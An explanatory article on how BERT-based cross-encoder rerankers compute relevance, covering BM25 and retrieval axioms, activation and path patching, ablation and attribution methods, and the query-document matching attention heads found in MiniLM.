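# How cross-encoder rerankers compute relevance: what causal and circuit studies have found

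## What a cross-encoder reranker computes

A cross-encoder reranker is a neural network that takes a search query and one document together and returns a single number that estimates the document's relevance to the query. Search engines use rerankers to reorder a short list of results that a faster method has found, and systems in which a language model answers from retrieved texts use them to choose those texts. The best-studied rerankers are versions of BERT, a language model that Google presented in October 2018. They rank much better than the word-counting formulas that came before them. They learn how to rank during training, so researchers have had to examine the trained networks to work out the rule they use.

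The reranker comes second in the search pipeline because it is slow. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (Lin, Nogueira and Yates, 2021) points out that running BERT on a million texts for every query is impractical, since the waiting time grows in proportion to the size of the collection. A fast retriever therefore goes first, usually keyword search over an inverted index, which is a table that lists the documents containing each word. This search can return a thousand candidates in tens of milliseconds. The reranker then scores each candidate separately, and the engine sorts the candidates by score.

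Nogueira and Cho (2019), in *Passage Re-ranking with BERT*, were the first to rerank passages with BERT. They tested it on MS MARCO, a collection of real Bing search questions paired with short web passages. They measured performance with MRR@10, the average across queries of one divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, with a query counting as zero if no relevant passage is in the top ten. The keyword formula BM25 alone scored 0.167 on the development queries. Reranking its top thousand passages raised the score to 0.347 with the smaller standard BERT model and 0.365 with the larger one. The best previous system on the leaderboard had scored 0.278.

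A reranker cannot promote a passage it never receives. Lin and colleagues report runs with a stronger implementation of BM25 in which the first 1,000 results held about 86% of the passages marked as relevant. Increasing the number of candidates from 1,000 to 10,000 raised MRR@10 only from 0.372 to 0.377, and 50,000 candidates brought no further gain. The keyword step mainly saves computing time, and the reranker makes most of the fine distinctions between passages.

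### BM25 and the retrieval axioms

BM25 matters here for a second reason. Besides being the usual first retriever, it is the formula with which researchers compare the inner workings of a reranker. For a query *q* and a document *d* it is

$$\mathrm{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q\cap d}\mathrm{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{\mathrm{tf}(t,d)\,(k_1+1)}{\mathrm{tf}(t,d)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{\mathrm{avgdl}}\right)}$$

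$$\mathrm{IDF}(t)=\log\frac{N-\mathrm{df}(t)+0.5}{\mathrm{df}(t)+0.5}$$

The sum runs over the query terms that occur in the document. Inverse document frequency (IDF) measures how rare a term is, using the number of documents in the collection, *N*, and the number that contain the term, df(*t*). The fraction beside it depends on the number of times the term occurs in this document, tf(*t*,*d*), the document's length, |*d*|, and the average document length, avgdl. The constant *k*₁ sets how quickly repetitions of a term stop adding to the score, and *b* sets how strongly document length affects it.

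Suppose the query is "Wellesley college" and, in a collection of one million documents, 100 contain "Wellesley" and 100,000 contain "college". With natural logarithms, the IDF is 9.21 for "Wellesley" and 2.20 for "college". Let *k*₁ be 1.2. In a document of average length, the bracket in the denominator equals 1, so one occurrence of a term gives 2.2/2.2 = 1.0, two give 4.4/3.2 = 1.38, and three give 6.6/4.2 = 1.57. Each further occurrence adds less, and the fraction never reaches 2.2, an effect called term saturation.

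Length enters through the bracket. With *b* at 0.75, a document twice the average length has a bracket of 1.75. One occurrence is then worth 0.71 instead of 1.0, and three are worth 1.29 instead of 1.57. Four documents show the parts working together:

| Document | "Wellesley" | "college" | Length | BM25 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | average | 11.40 |
| B | 0 | 3 | average | 3.45 |
| C | 3 | 1 | average | 16.66 |
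| D | 3 | 1 | twice average | 13.47 |

Document B's score would stay below 4.84 even if it repeated "college" a thousand times, well short of what a single "Wellesley" adds. The constants vary in practice. *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues, 2026) takes its candidates from a BM25 with *k*₁ = 0.9 and *b* = 0.4, which levels off after fewer repetitions of a term and penalises length less.

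BM25 counts a query term only if it matches a word in the document exactly, apart from trimmed word endings. Lin and colleagues give the example of a search for "tragic love story", which doesn't match Shakespeare's phrase "star-crossed lovers". BM25 also treats each query term independently and ignores word order.

Researchers often break a formula like this into retrieval axioms, formal rules that any sensible ranking function should obey. Under one axiom, TFC1, documents with more occurrences of the query terms should score higher. *Pathway to Relevance* (Lu, Chen and Eickhoff, 2025) illustrates it with the sentence "Quebec is a small city in Canada" and a copy with an extra "Quebec" at the end. For a query about Quebec, a ranker that follows TFC1 scores the copy higher. A human judge might not prefer the copy, which is worse prose, but the pair isolates the effect of repeating a query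 term.

Other axioms cover the remaining parts of BM25. TDC requires higher scores for documents that contain the rarer query terms, TFC2 requires each further repetition of a query term to add less, and LNC1 requires a lower score when text unrelated to the query is added. Lu and colleagues also use STMC1, an axiom that BM25 does not meet. It requires a higher score for a document containing words close in meaning to a query term, such as "Toronto" where the query has "Quebec".

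A ranker can violate the axioms used to analyse ranking behaviour and still rank well. Lin and colleagues describe a test by Câmara and Hauff (2020) in which a compressed BERT satisfied a set of axioms much less often than a classical word-based ranking model did, yet ranked far better. That result is evidence against the idea that a reranker merely reproduces BM25. Another experiment in their survey suggests that a reranker does capture the signals in BM25. If it lacked them, mixing the BM25 score into its own should help, but on MS MARCO every increase in the weight of the BM25 score lowered MRR@10. Lin and colleagues caution that this does not settle the matter, because other BERT systems did gain from adding keyword scores. Neither experiment examined the network's internal computation. Lu and colleagues examined it in one cross-encoder and report parts that behave like the components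 of BM25.

### One query and one passage through the network

Their example pairs the query "Where is Wellesley" with the passage "Wellesley is a college in Massachusetts". The cross-encoder receives both as one sequence:

[CLS] where is wellesley [SEP] wellesley is a college in massachusetts [SEP]

[SEP] is a separator. [CLS] is a special first token that stands for no word, and the model computes the score from the information it ends up holding. If every word stays whole, the sequence has 12 tokens. But BERT's tokenizer, which has a vocabulary of about 30,000 pieces, often splits words. For example, "biking" becomes "bi" and "##king". The whole sequence can have at most 512 tokens, and Nogueira and Cho limited the query to 64 of them.

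Each token becomes a vector, a list of 384 to 1,024 numbers depending on the model. The vector is the sum of three learned parts: a token embedding for the word piece, a position embedding for its place in the sequence, and a segment embedding that marks the query side or the document side. Lin and colleagues report that removing segment embeddings lowered MRR@10 from 0.365 to 0.359, so the separators seem to be enough to keep query and document apart. Removing position embeddings reduced the model to a bag of words and lowered MRR@10 to 0.307, which is still far above BM25. Much of the model's advantage over BM25 must therefore come from the words rather than their order.

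The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, which this literature counts from 0, so that a 12-layer model has layers 0 to 11. Every layer has an attention step and a feed-forward step. The attention step consists of several heads working in parallel, and each head computes, for the token at position *j*,

$$\mathrm{head}(x_j)=\sum_i \mathrm{softmax}_i\!\left(\frac{(W_Q x_j)\cdot(W_K x_i)}{\sqrt{d_H}}\right)W_V\,x_i$$

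Here *x*ⱼ is the current vector of the receiving token, and *x*ᵢ runs over the vectors of all tokens in the sequence, including *j*. The head multiplies *x*ⱼ by a learned matrix, *W*_Q, to get a query (unrelated to the search query), and multiplies each *x*ᵢ by two other learned matrices, *W*_K and *W*_V, to get a key and a value. The dot product of the query and a key is large when they point in similar directions. Dividing the dot products by the square root of *d*_H, the number of dimensions the head works in, keeps them in a moderate range, and the softmax turns them into positive weights that add up to 1. The head then returns the average of the values, using these weights.

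For the Wellesley pair, each head produces a 12-by-12 grid of weights. Eighteen of these weights set how much the three query words receive from the six document words, and another eighteen set how much the document words receive from the query words. A head whose matrices gave high dot products to identical words would put most of the weight for the query's "wellesley" on the document's "wellesley", and would copy information about the match into the query token. The architecture makes such a head possible, but whether a model has one depends on its training.

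The feed-forward step processes each token's vector separately. It passes the vector through a wider layer, often with four times as many neurons as the vector has entries, and projects the result back to the original size. Information therefore moves between tokens only through attention.

Both steps add their output to the existing vector, which interpretability researchers call the residual stream. An early head can write something into the stream at the position of "wellesley", and a head eight layers later can read it there directly. BERT rescales the vector after each addition, a step called layer normalisation. The stream is therefore not a plain sum of contributions, which makes it harder to measure how much any one head contributed to the final score.

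After the last layer the model discards every vector except the one at [CLS]. A small classifier turns that vector into the score:

$$P=\sigma\left(w_2\cdot\tanh(W_1 x_{[\mathrm{CLS}]}+b_1)+b_2\right)$$

The parameters *W*₁, *w*₂, *b*₁ and *b*₂ are learned, and the sigmoid function σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The value before the sigmoid is the logit. Many experiments measure changes in the logit because the sigmoid shrinks differences near 0 and 1. The MonoBERT models instead have two outputs, "relevant" and "not relevant", with a softmax over them, which Vast and colleagues note is equivalent to a single output with a sigmoid.

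This design limits where a comparison can take place. In layer 0, the attention heads receive only the embeddings, so they can detect that the same word occurs twice but cannot use its context. In the final layer, only the information that reaches [CLS] can affect the score, because the model discards the other tokens' outputs. So in a 12-layer model, an exchange between query tokens and document tokens can affect the score only if it happens in layers 0 to 10.

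Fine-tuning sets all these matrices. Nogueira and Cho started from a BERT model that Google had trained on general text. They gave it query-passage pairs labeled relevant or non-relevant and adjusted it to lower the cross-entropy loss, which is high when the model assigns a low probability to the correct label. They used 12.8 million pairs, less than 2% of the training set, and three more days of training brought no improvement. The loss does not include term counts, term rarity or passage length, so if a trained reranker tracks them, it does so because they help predict the labels.

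### The three models most studied

Most of the findings come from three cross-encoders. Vast and colleagues analyse all three. Lu and colleagues analyse only one of them, the MiniLM model, which they chose for its strong results on common benchmarks.

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Vector size | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM-L12 | 12 | 12 | 384 | 33 million |
| MonoBERT-base | 12 | 12 | 768 | 110 million |
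| MonoBERT-large | 24 | 16 | 1,024 | 340 million |

MiniLM-L12 is a distilled model. Before any training on search data, it was trained to reproduce the self-attention of a larger network. Each of its attention heads has 32 dimensions, compared with 64 in the other two models. Later work gave the name MonoBERT to Nogueira and Cho's design. Both MonoBERT models start from BERT's original pretraining, which trains the network to predict hidden words and to predict whether one segment of text followed another in the source. The second task resembles ranking in form, because the network takes in two segments and produces one output about how they relate.

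Vast and colleagues use MonoBERT-base as a control. It has the same depth as MiniLM and the same pretraining as MonoBERT-large, so a trait it shares with only one of them hints at the cause. However, they could not find a ready-made MonoBERT-base, so they fine-tuned their own with a contrastive loss, which trains the model to pick out one relevant passage from among seven non-relevant ones. MonoBERT-large was trained on single labelled pairs, and the makers of the MiniLM reranker never published their loss. Differences between the models could therefore come from fine-tuning as well as from size, depth or pretraining.

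### When query and document meet

A bi-encoder also scores relevance, but it encodes the query and the document in separate passes, producing one vector for each, and then compares the vectors with a simple measure such as the dot product. A search engine can therefore compute all document vectors in advance and look up the nearest ones when a query arrives. Because document tokens never have access to query tokens, the comparison can happen only after encoding. The drawback is that the same document vector has to work for every possible query.

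Ranking networks from before BERT also performed their steps in a fixed order. Lin and colleagues describe interaction-based models, a family of these networks, which first computed the similarity of every query word to every document word, then extracted features from the resulting grid, and finally turned the features into a score. Their designers decided where each step took place, whereas the design of a cross-encoder does not assign steps to particular layers. All its layers have the same form, and every token can receive information from every other token from layer 0 onwards.

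A cross-encoder allows query and document tokens to attend to each other in every layer, but a trained model may not use all of these connections. Attention heads in the lower layers could give almost no weight to the other text, so that the query and document are processed separately until near the top, much as in a bi-encoder. Query and document tokens also need not attend to each other directly, since [CLS] could collect information from both and compare it. When the comparison happens is therefore an empirical question, with two main candidate answers.

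One account is that the model encodes first and compares later. Lin and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Zhan and colleagues, which reports that the lower layers of BERT mainly build representations of the two texts, and the higher layers capture their interaction and predict relevance. This is plausible. Whether "bank" refers to a river or to finance depends on the words around it, so a model might do well to work out meanings before matching them. If the account is right, a search engine could run the lower layers on every document ahead of time, as it does with a bi-encoder.

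Alternatively, a cross-encoder may encode and compare the query and document at the same time, starting in the first layer. Two copies of "Wellesley" have the same token embedding, so a head in layer 0 can match them without context. The query may also help the model encode the document. For example, "bank" in a document is easier to interpret when the query says "mortgage". The training loss does not reward a model for delaying the comparison until encoding is finished.

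In 2021 Lin and colleagues called the explanations of how BERT ranks texts "incomplete, to some extent inconsistent, and largely unsatisfying". Part of the difficulty was that an attention weight between a query word and a document word measures how much of one vector went into the other, but not whether the score depends on it. To test this, an experimenter has to block a connection or patch in an activation from another input while the network runs, and measure how much the score changes.

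## How causal interventions are run on a ranking model

Before researchers intervened on rankers, they mostly examined attention weights or trained probes. A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's hidden vectors to predict a property such as how often a query term occurs in the document. If the probe succeeds, the vectors contain that information, but the ranker may never use it. The probe may also do much of the computation itself, and Vast and colleagues warn that the results of very flexible probes are especially hard to interpret.

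Attention weights share this weakness. In BERT models, for instance, much of the attention goes to [SEP], apparently because a head's attention weights must sum to one even when it has nothing to match. Both methods find only correlations between a model's internal state and some property of the text.

### Activation patching

Activation patching copies one activation from one run of the model into another. Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff (2024), in *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models*, adapted it to ranking. They start from a query and a document, for example "average snowfall nyc" and "The average snowfall is 75 cm per year in NYC." The perturbed document has an extra "snowfall" at the end. The baseline document has a filler word there instead, usually "a", because the two versions need the same number of tokens for their activations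 to line up. The experiment then takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the baseline document and record the score.
2. Run it on the perturbed document, record the score and store the activations.
3. Run it on the baseline document again, but replace one activation, such as the output of a single head, with the stored one. The later layers compute as usual and produce a patched score.

The normalised effect is the share of the score difference that the patch restores:

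$$\text{effect}=\frac{s_{\text{patched}}-s_{\text{baseline}}}{s_{\text{perturbed}}-s_{\text{baseline}}}$$

Suppose the baseline document scores 2.0 and the perturbed document 5.0. These numbers and those in the table are invented.

| Activation patched | Patched score | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Head B | 2.0 | 0 |
| Head C | 5.6 | 1.2 |
| Head D | 1.4 | −0.2 |

Head A alone restores half of the rise in score, head B restores none of it, head C restores more than all of it, and head D lowers the score. These fractions need not add up to 1, since head A may act on the score through head C, in which case both effects include the same signal.

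Experimenters can also patch the output of a whole attention or feed-forward step, or the residual stream at one token. Patching one token at a time shows where in the text the signal is at a given layer, and patching one head at a time shows which heads carry it. Chen and colleagues always copy from the document they expect to score higher into the run on the other document, so they reverse the direction of patching when a perturbation removes query terms.

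A large effect is evidence that the signal is present in this activation, and that the activation is enough to raise the score when everything else stays as in the baseline run. It is not evidence that the activation is necessary, because another head may carry a copy of the same signal. The normalised effect can also mislead when the perturbation hardly changes the score, because the denominator is then close to zero and a tiny shift looks like a large effect.

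Savolainen, Amjad and Petcu (2025), in *Interpreting Multilingual and Document-Length Sensitive Relevance Computations in Neural Retrieval Models*, point out another problem. The formula assumes that the perturbation always moves the score in the expected direction. Suppose the extra query term lowers the score from 2.0 to 1.4, and a patch lowers it to 1.7. The effect is 0.5, the same as for head A, although this patch makes the document look less relevant.

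### Minimal pairs for four axioms

If two documents differ in length, topic and wording at once, patching cannot show which difference a head responds to. Researchers can use retrieval axioms to change one property at a time. Rosset, Mitra and colleagues (2019) altered documents this way for training in *An Axiomatic Approach to Regularizing Neural Ranking Models*, adding a loss term based on whether the ranker and the axiom agreed about which version was better. *Towards Axiomatic Explanations for Neural Ranking Models* (2021) describes a pipeline for building diagnostic datasets, each of which fulfils one axiom, to test which search heuristics a neural ranker can learn. Lu and colleagues start from 10,000 MS MARCO query-document pairs and use their diagnostic datasets to locate the parts of a ranker that produce its output, whereas earlier datasets of this kind were used to test the output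 itself.

| Dataset | Baseline document | Perturbation | Signal under test |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFC1 | A document from the collection | Append one more query term | Exact term matches |
| STMC1 | A document from the collection | Append a word similar to a query term | Matches in meaning |
| TFC2 | Five sentences that each begin with a pronoun | Put the query term back, one sentence at a time | Term saturation |
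| LNC1 | A document from the collection | Append more and more unrelated sentences | Document length |

For STMC1, Lu and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to generate 20 candidate words for each query term, then kept the one whose embedding was most similar to the query term's. The dataset may therefore be less useful for studying similarities that a model can recognise only from context.

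GPT-4o also wrote the TFC2 sentences. A baseline such as "It is in Canada. It is fun." becomes "Quebec is in Canada. It is fun." and then "Quebec is in Canada. Quebec is fun." Each step replaces a pronoun with the name, so the term count rises while the length stays almost the same. For LNC1, the unrelated sentences come from another query's material.

Lu and colleagues patched activations mainly with TFC1 and STMC1. They used TFC2 and LNC1 mostly to track how a head's attention changes as terms or sentences are added. Such a trend shows that the head responds to repetition or length, but doesn't show that the score depends on that response. They built no dataset for TDC, the axiom about rare terms, and instead studied word rarity by editing the model's embeddings.

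The effect of these perturbations depends on which term is inserted and where. In an example with five queries, Chen and colleagues found that an inserted query term raised the score less the closer it was to the end of the document. They suspect this is because titles come first in the training data. They also advise against picking the term at random, because a random pick from "What is the acceptance rate at Wellesley?" could be "the", which would barely change the score and leave nothing to trace.

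Chen and colleagues kept the 100 queries whose scores changed most on average. This gives patching a clear signal, but it limits the results to queries where an extra term affects the score unusually strongly. Adding a stray word to the end of a document also makes the text unnatural, though they report that a qualitative check showed no significant difference when they inserted terms in more natural contexts.

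### The first patched ranker: TAS-B

Chen and colleagues ran their experiments on TAS-B, a bi-encoder with 6 layers and 12 heads per layer. Its small size matters because the method repeats the run for every component. They retrieved the top 100 documents for each of about 6,800 MS MARCO queries, perturbed the documents, and kept the 100 most responsive queries.

They first patched the residual stream token by token. In the early layers, the effect came from the inserted word and from earlier occurrences of the same word in the document. By layers 4 and 5, it had moved to [CLS], whose vector TAS-B uses to represent the whole document. When they then patched individual heads, four stood out (0.9, 1.6, 2.3 and 3.8). When they patched all four at once, the baseline document scored at least as high as the perturbed one.

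In heads 0.9 and 1.6, the inserted word attends mainly to other copies of itself, so Chen and colleagues call these duplicate token heads. Heads 2.3 and 3.8 do not attend to duplicates. The proposed explanation is that the early pair writes a term-frequency signal into the residual stream and the later pair uses it to build a broader representation of relevance. Patching each head separately cannot confirm that the later pair uses the early pair's signal. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues disabled the four heads and performance dropped significantly, which is evidence that TAS-B also needs them.

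Two results limit the claim that these heads count terms. The heads had a strong effect on the top 10% of documents for each query and almost none on the bottom 10%. When Chen and colleagues replaced every occurrence of a query term with filler words, patching identified no important heads, though a general term counter should respond to removing a word as well as adding one. The researchers suggest that the heads amplify relevance that the model has already detected.

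TAS-B is a bi-encoder, so it encodes the document without access to the query, and its duplicate token heads can only match one document word to another. The study shows that patching can locate a frequency signal in a transformer ranker and that a few heads can carry much of it, but it cannot show how or when a cross-encoder compares a query with a document. Lu and colleagues later looked in MiniLM for heads that match query words to document words.

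### What later studies reproduced

Savolainen and colleagues repeated the TAS-B experiments on the original dataset and found the same four heads when the extra term came at the end of the document. When it came at the beginning, every head's effect was close to zero, and three of the four had the lowest values of any head. Van Marken and Petcu (2025), in *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers*, revised the original code and found three heads (0.9, 1.6 and 2.3), which also had a negative effect when the term came first. The four-head result is therefore mostly reproducible, but it depends on where the term is inserted. A head that counted occurrences regardless of position should not change sign in this way.

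Savolainen and colleagues then tried Spanish and Chinese versions of MS MARCO. Patching by token gave results much like those for English, with the signal at the inserted word and later at [CLS], but no individual head stood out. This may be because TAS-B was trained on English text. The null result is weak evidence of how a multilingual ranker would behave.

In their test of document length, adding a single irrelevant word did not reliably lower the score, so they doubled the document's length by repeating "guantanamo", a word absent from their data. The baseline had padding tokens, which the model masks out, in the same positions. Only [CLS] showed an effect, in the later layers. When the added words were at the end, nearly every head had a mildly positive effect, so the signal was not confined to a few components. A long run of one odd word differs from ordinary irrelevant text in more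 than length, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of those other differences.

Van Marken and Petcu also built a stricter test of saturation. Their baseline document has *K* added copies of the query term plus a filler, and the perturbed one has *K* + 1 copies, for *K* from 1 to 10. In trials with up to 50 copies, each addition beyond the tenth raised the score by less than 0.5%. They report a group of heads in TAS-B that encodes these diminishing returns.

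*MechIR* (Parry, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is a software package that supports activation patching in both bi-encoders and cross-encoders. Its demonstration uses 1,000 query-document pairs from two TREC test collections to compare the effects of adding a random query term and adding the rarest one. The effects in the bi-encoder were diffuse, with no dominant head, whereas several heads in the cross-encoder responded consistently, most of them in the final layers and some in the middle, particularly for rare terms.

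The diffuse pattern does not fit well with the four prominent heads in TAS-B. Query selection may explain part of the difference, since Chen and colleagues kept only the most responsive queries and the MechIR sample was not filtered this way. The MechIR demonstration is brief and includes no ablations, so it is weak evidence about either architecture.

### Path patching

Activation patching measures everything that follows from a change. Suppose an early head in a cross-encoder writes a match into the query's "wellesley" and a late head carries it to [CLS]. Patching either head will raise the score. Yet the early head cannot affect the score directly, because the classifier receives only the vector at [CLS]. Path patching separates the two roles by testing one connection at a time, from a sender to a receiver. Lu and colleagues describe it as four forward passes:

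1. Run the baseline input and store all activations.
2. Run the perturbed input and store all activations.
3. Run the baseline input with the sender's activation from pass 2. Freeze all other activations at their baseline values and recompute only the receiver.
4. Run the baseline input once more with the receiver's new value in place, and measure the change in the logit.

Freezing the other components in pass 3 blocks every indirect path from the sender to the receiver, so any change in the receiver must have come directly from the sender through the residual stream.

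Lu and colleagues search backwards through the model, first making the logit the receiver and testing which heads influence it directly. Those heads become the next receivers, and the process repeats until the search reaches the embeddings. When the receiver is a head, they patch its value vectors, which hold the content it passes on. Patching its query or key vectors would instead test what determines where it attends. In MiniLM, the search led from a few late heads, through two intermediate ones, to a larger set of heads that match terms.

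Path patching can show that a signal travels along a particular connection and that the connection is enough to move the score, but it can miss contributions. The experimenter has to set a cut-off at every step, and any component below it is left out of the circuit, along with everything upstream of that component. Lu and colleagues describe the cut-off for their late heads in one place as the top 30% of causal importance and in another as a rise of more than 30% in the ranking score. Many small contributions could each fall below such a cut-off even if together they matter as much as one large one.

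The search also traces only the signal that the document pair contains. With TFC1, it traces an extra query term but not, for example, factual knowledge that the model might use to judge a passage. Computation is another limit. MiniLM has 144 heads, so testing each one against the logit on 2,000 pairs takes 288,000 interventions before the search moves upstream.

### Methods that scale to more models

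Vast and colleagues used ablation, neuron integrated gradients and information bottlenecks to compare three models on ten datasets, because they judged that patching would take too much compute.

Ablation disables a component and measures how much performance drops. Zero ablation replaces the component's output with zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with its average over many inputs. A drop shows that the intact model needs the component, but not what the component does. Part of the drop may also occur because later layers receive a vector unlike any in training, a risk that mean ablation reduces. If performance doesn't drop, the model may still use the component, since another component may do the same job.

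Vast and colleagues ablate connections between parts of the input. They write X ← Y for attention that carries information from part Y to part X. To block a direction, they set its attention weights to zero in all heads from layer 0 up to a chosen layer. They then compare the new ranking with the original using nDCG@10, which measures the quality of the top ten results and gives more credit for relevant documents near the top.

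Removing attention weights after the softmax leaks information, because the softmax has already taken the blocked tokens into account. For example, [CLS] might give 90% of its attention to a relevant document and 10% to itself, but only 40% to an irrelevant document and 60% to itself. Blocking the document leaves a self-attention weight of 0.1 in the first case and 0.6 in the second, so that weight still depends on the document that [CLS] supposedly cannot access. The leak can be large. When Vast and colleagues allowed [CLS] in MiniLM to receive information only from itself, in every layer, the model kept about 80% of its performance. Setting the blocked tokens' scores to minus infinity before the softmax would close this particular leak, but it would also increase the weights on the remaining tokens.

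Neuron integrated gradients estimates the importance of every component without disabling any. It begins with a neutral input **x**′, in which padding tokens replace part of the text, and moves in small steps from its embeddings to those of the real input **x**. For a neuron *y* the attribution is

$$A_y=\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S(t)}{\partial a_y(t)}\cdot a_y'(t)\;dt$$

Here *t* is the position along the path, from 0 at **x**′ to 1 at **x**. *S*(*t*) is the model's output at that point, and *a*_y(*t*) is the neuron's activation there. The first factor measures how sensitive the output is to the activation, and the second, *a*_y′(*t*), is the rate at which the activation changes. If an activation rises by 2 while each unit adds 0.1 to the output, the attribution is 0.2. The same rise gives an attribution of 0 where the output is insensitive to the activation.

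Vast and colleagues replace the output with σ(z(**x**₊) − z(**x**₋)), where z is the logit, **x**₊ pairs a query with a relevant passage, and **x**₋ pairs the same query with a non-relevant one. The attributions then reflect what separates the two passages. They compute attributions for attention weights and feed-forward neurons, sum them over tokens, and average over many queries to find components that matter for ranking in general.

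The scores locate components but do not prove that they are necessary or sufficient, and Vast and colleagues did not ablate the top components to check. The scores also depend on the choice of neutral input, and the points between padding and real words do not correspond to actual text. A high score also does not show what a component does. In the two MonoBERT models, attention towards [SEP] scored as important, but the feed-forward neurons at [SEP] did not. Vast and colleagues conclude that [SEP] is probably a sink for surplus attention and carries no relevance information in these models.

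An information bottleneck approaches the problem from the other side, by removing as much information as possible while preserving the prediction. Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers*, introduced the method for BERT. They replace a layer's output *X* with a mixture of signal and noise:

$$T=\mu\odot X+(1-\mu)\odot\varepsilon$$

The noise ε has the same mean and variance as *X*. Each entry of the mask μ lies between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the signal intact and 0 replaces it with noise. Training leaves the network unchanged and adjusts only the mask, to minimise

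$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_X\!\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(T\mid X)\,\|\,Q(T)\big)\right]$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions. The second is an upper bound on how much information *T* still holds about *X*, where *Q* is the distribution of pure noise. β sets how heavily that information is penalised.

To test the bottleneck method, Jiang and colleagues deleted the 11% of tokens with the highest attributions and measured how much the probability of the target class fell. On film reviews, it fell by 0.229 with the bottleneck and by 0.090 with integrated gradients. On news topics, the bottleneck did slightly worse, with a fall of 0.029 against 0.036. The results also depended on β and on which layer held the bottleneck.

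Vast and colleagues use learned masks as bottlenecks on the attention between parts of the input, in all layers at once. Because the masks are learned together, the method accounts for how connections work in combination, which separate ablations miss. If the masked model still ranks well, the surviving connections are jointly sufficient. On the TREC 2019 test queries, MiniLM's nDCG@10 fell from 0.74 to 0.71 when masked, and no model's change on any dataset was statistically significant. Each surviving connection may not be necessary, since a different mask might preserve the ranking equally well. The masks also depend on training settings, and the same settings gave less accurate results for MonoBERT-large than for the smaller models.

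## Attention heads that match query terms to document terms

Lu and colleagues' backward search in MiniLM ended at 13 attention heads, which they call matching heads. These heads pass information to a query token from document tokens that are the same word or a similar one. The duplicate token heads in TAS-B could not pass information between the query and the document.

Every layer from 0 to 8 has at least one head that matches query terms to document terms. Layer 8 has three (8.0, 8.1 and 8.8), layers 5 and 6 have two each (5.7, 5.9, 6.3 and 6.5), and the other layers have one each (0.8, 1.7, 2.1, 3.1, 4.9 and 7.9).

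### How path patching found them

Lu and colleagues ran path patching on 2,000 random query-document pairs from TFC1, where the document gains a query term, and STMC1, where it gains a word of similar meaning. With four late heads as receivers, they found that the senders were the matching heads and a pair of heads that pass information among the query tokens. When they patched into that pair, the senders were again the matching heads. Information about a match can therefore reach the late heads directly or through other query tokens.

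These heads might only have been passing on matches that earlier components had computed. To check, the researchers patched the residual stream into the matching heads, using 100 random pairs. The embeddings had the strongest direct effect, and earlier attention and feed-forward steps had very little. The researchers stopped tracing there and identified the matching heads as the place where the match first arises.

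Patching shows that a head affects the score, but researchers infer what these heads do from their attention patterns. In the Wellesley example, the query's "wellesley" attends strongly to the document's "wellesley" and more weakly to "college". The head copies information from those positions into the residual stream at the query's "wellesley", which then contains some information about the match. Document tokens also attend to matching query tokens, but the late heads take their information from the query tokens.

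For each query token, Lu and colleagues add up the attention it pays to all document tokens:

$$\mathrm{MS}_h(q_i,d)=\sum_j A_h(q_i\leftarrow d_j)$$

Here *A*ₕ is the attention weight in head *h*. They treat this sum, the matching score, as an approximation of soft term frequency, which counts a term's occurrences and gives partial credit for similar words.

To test this reading, they correlated attention weights with the cosine similarity of the two tokens. The average correlation was 0.500 for the matching heads and 0.132 for all other heads. Even an ideal matching head would probably not show a perfect correlation, because the softmax makes attention a nonlinear function of similarity.

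The correlation is good evidence that these heads match words, but weaker evidence that they match similar but not identical words. Identical tokens have a cosine similarity of 1, so a head that responded only to exact copies would also have a positive correlation. For illustration, suppose one of 50 document tokens is a copy of the query token, and the similarities of the other 49 average 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1. A head that attended only to the copy would then have a correlation of about 0.70. Ruling this out would require recomputing the correlation without identical pairs, and Lu and colleagues do not report that figure.

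### Removing the heads

Lu and colleagues then mean-ablated all 13 heads and recorded the average logit on the documents with the added word.

| Dataset | Intact model | Matching heads ablated | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFC1 (extra query term) | 5.146 | −4.394 | 9.540 |
| STMC1 (extra similar word) | −1.998 | −4.611 | 2.613 |

Ablating these heads lowers the probability of relevance, computed as the sigmoid of the average score, from 0.99 to about 0.01 for TFC1 and from 0.12 to 0.01 for STMC1. The intact model clearly needs these heads. Together, the ablation and patching results are much stronger evidence than the attention patterns alone.

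The ablation removes the match from the one added word, but also every match that the document already contained and anything else the 13 heads do, so the drop does not measure the value of that word alone. Lu and colleagues report no comparison with 13 other heads from the same layers, so part of the drop could come from disabling 9% of the model's heads at once.

The size of each drop depends mostly on the starting score, because both datasets end up near −4.5, which may simply be the score this model gives when it finds no match. The almost fourfold difference between the drops therefore doesn't show that the heads matter almost four times as much for exact matches as for similar ones. Both datasets add one word to the same MS MARCO pairs, yet their average starting scores differ by more than 7 points, a gap that Lu and colleagues do not explain.

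### Exact and similar words use nearly the same heads

MiniLM seems to use the same route for exact and similar words. Lu and colleagues patched the model with TFC1 for exact words and STMC1 for similar ones, and found almost the same heads with both. Across all heads, the activation patching effects in the two datasets had a correlation of 0.96. With path patching, the correlation was 0.99 for direct effects on the logit and averaged 0.83 for effects on the late heads. The late heads changed the score more for exact matches, so the model seems to give those more weight.

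The way they chose the similar words may have inflated this agreement. For each query term, they kept the candidate with the closest embedding. An earlier preprint, *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25* (Lu, Chen and Eickhoff, 2025), specifies that these were the cross-encoder's own embeddings. In both datasets, this selection therefore favours heads that use those embeddings to match terms.

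The preprint used the cross-encoder's embeddings to measure similarity both when choosing test words and when correlating similarity with attention. Its conclusion that the heads work from embeddings therefore relies on the same measure. The result holds for words like "Quebec" and "Toronto", whose vectors are close before the model has processed any context, but it does not extend to phrases like "tragic love story" and "star-crossed lovers", whose similarity depends on the whole phrase.

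### Why attention can behave like a term count

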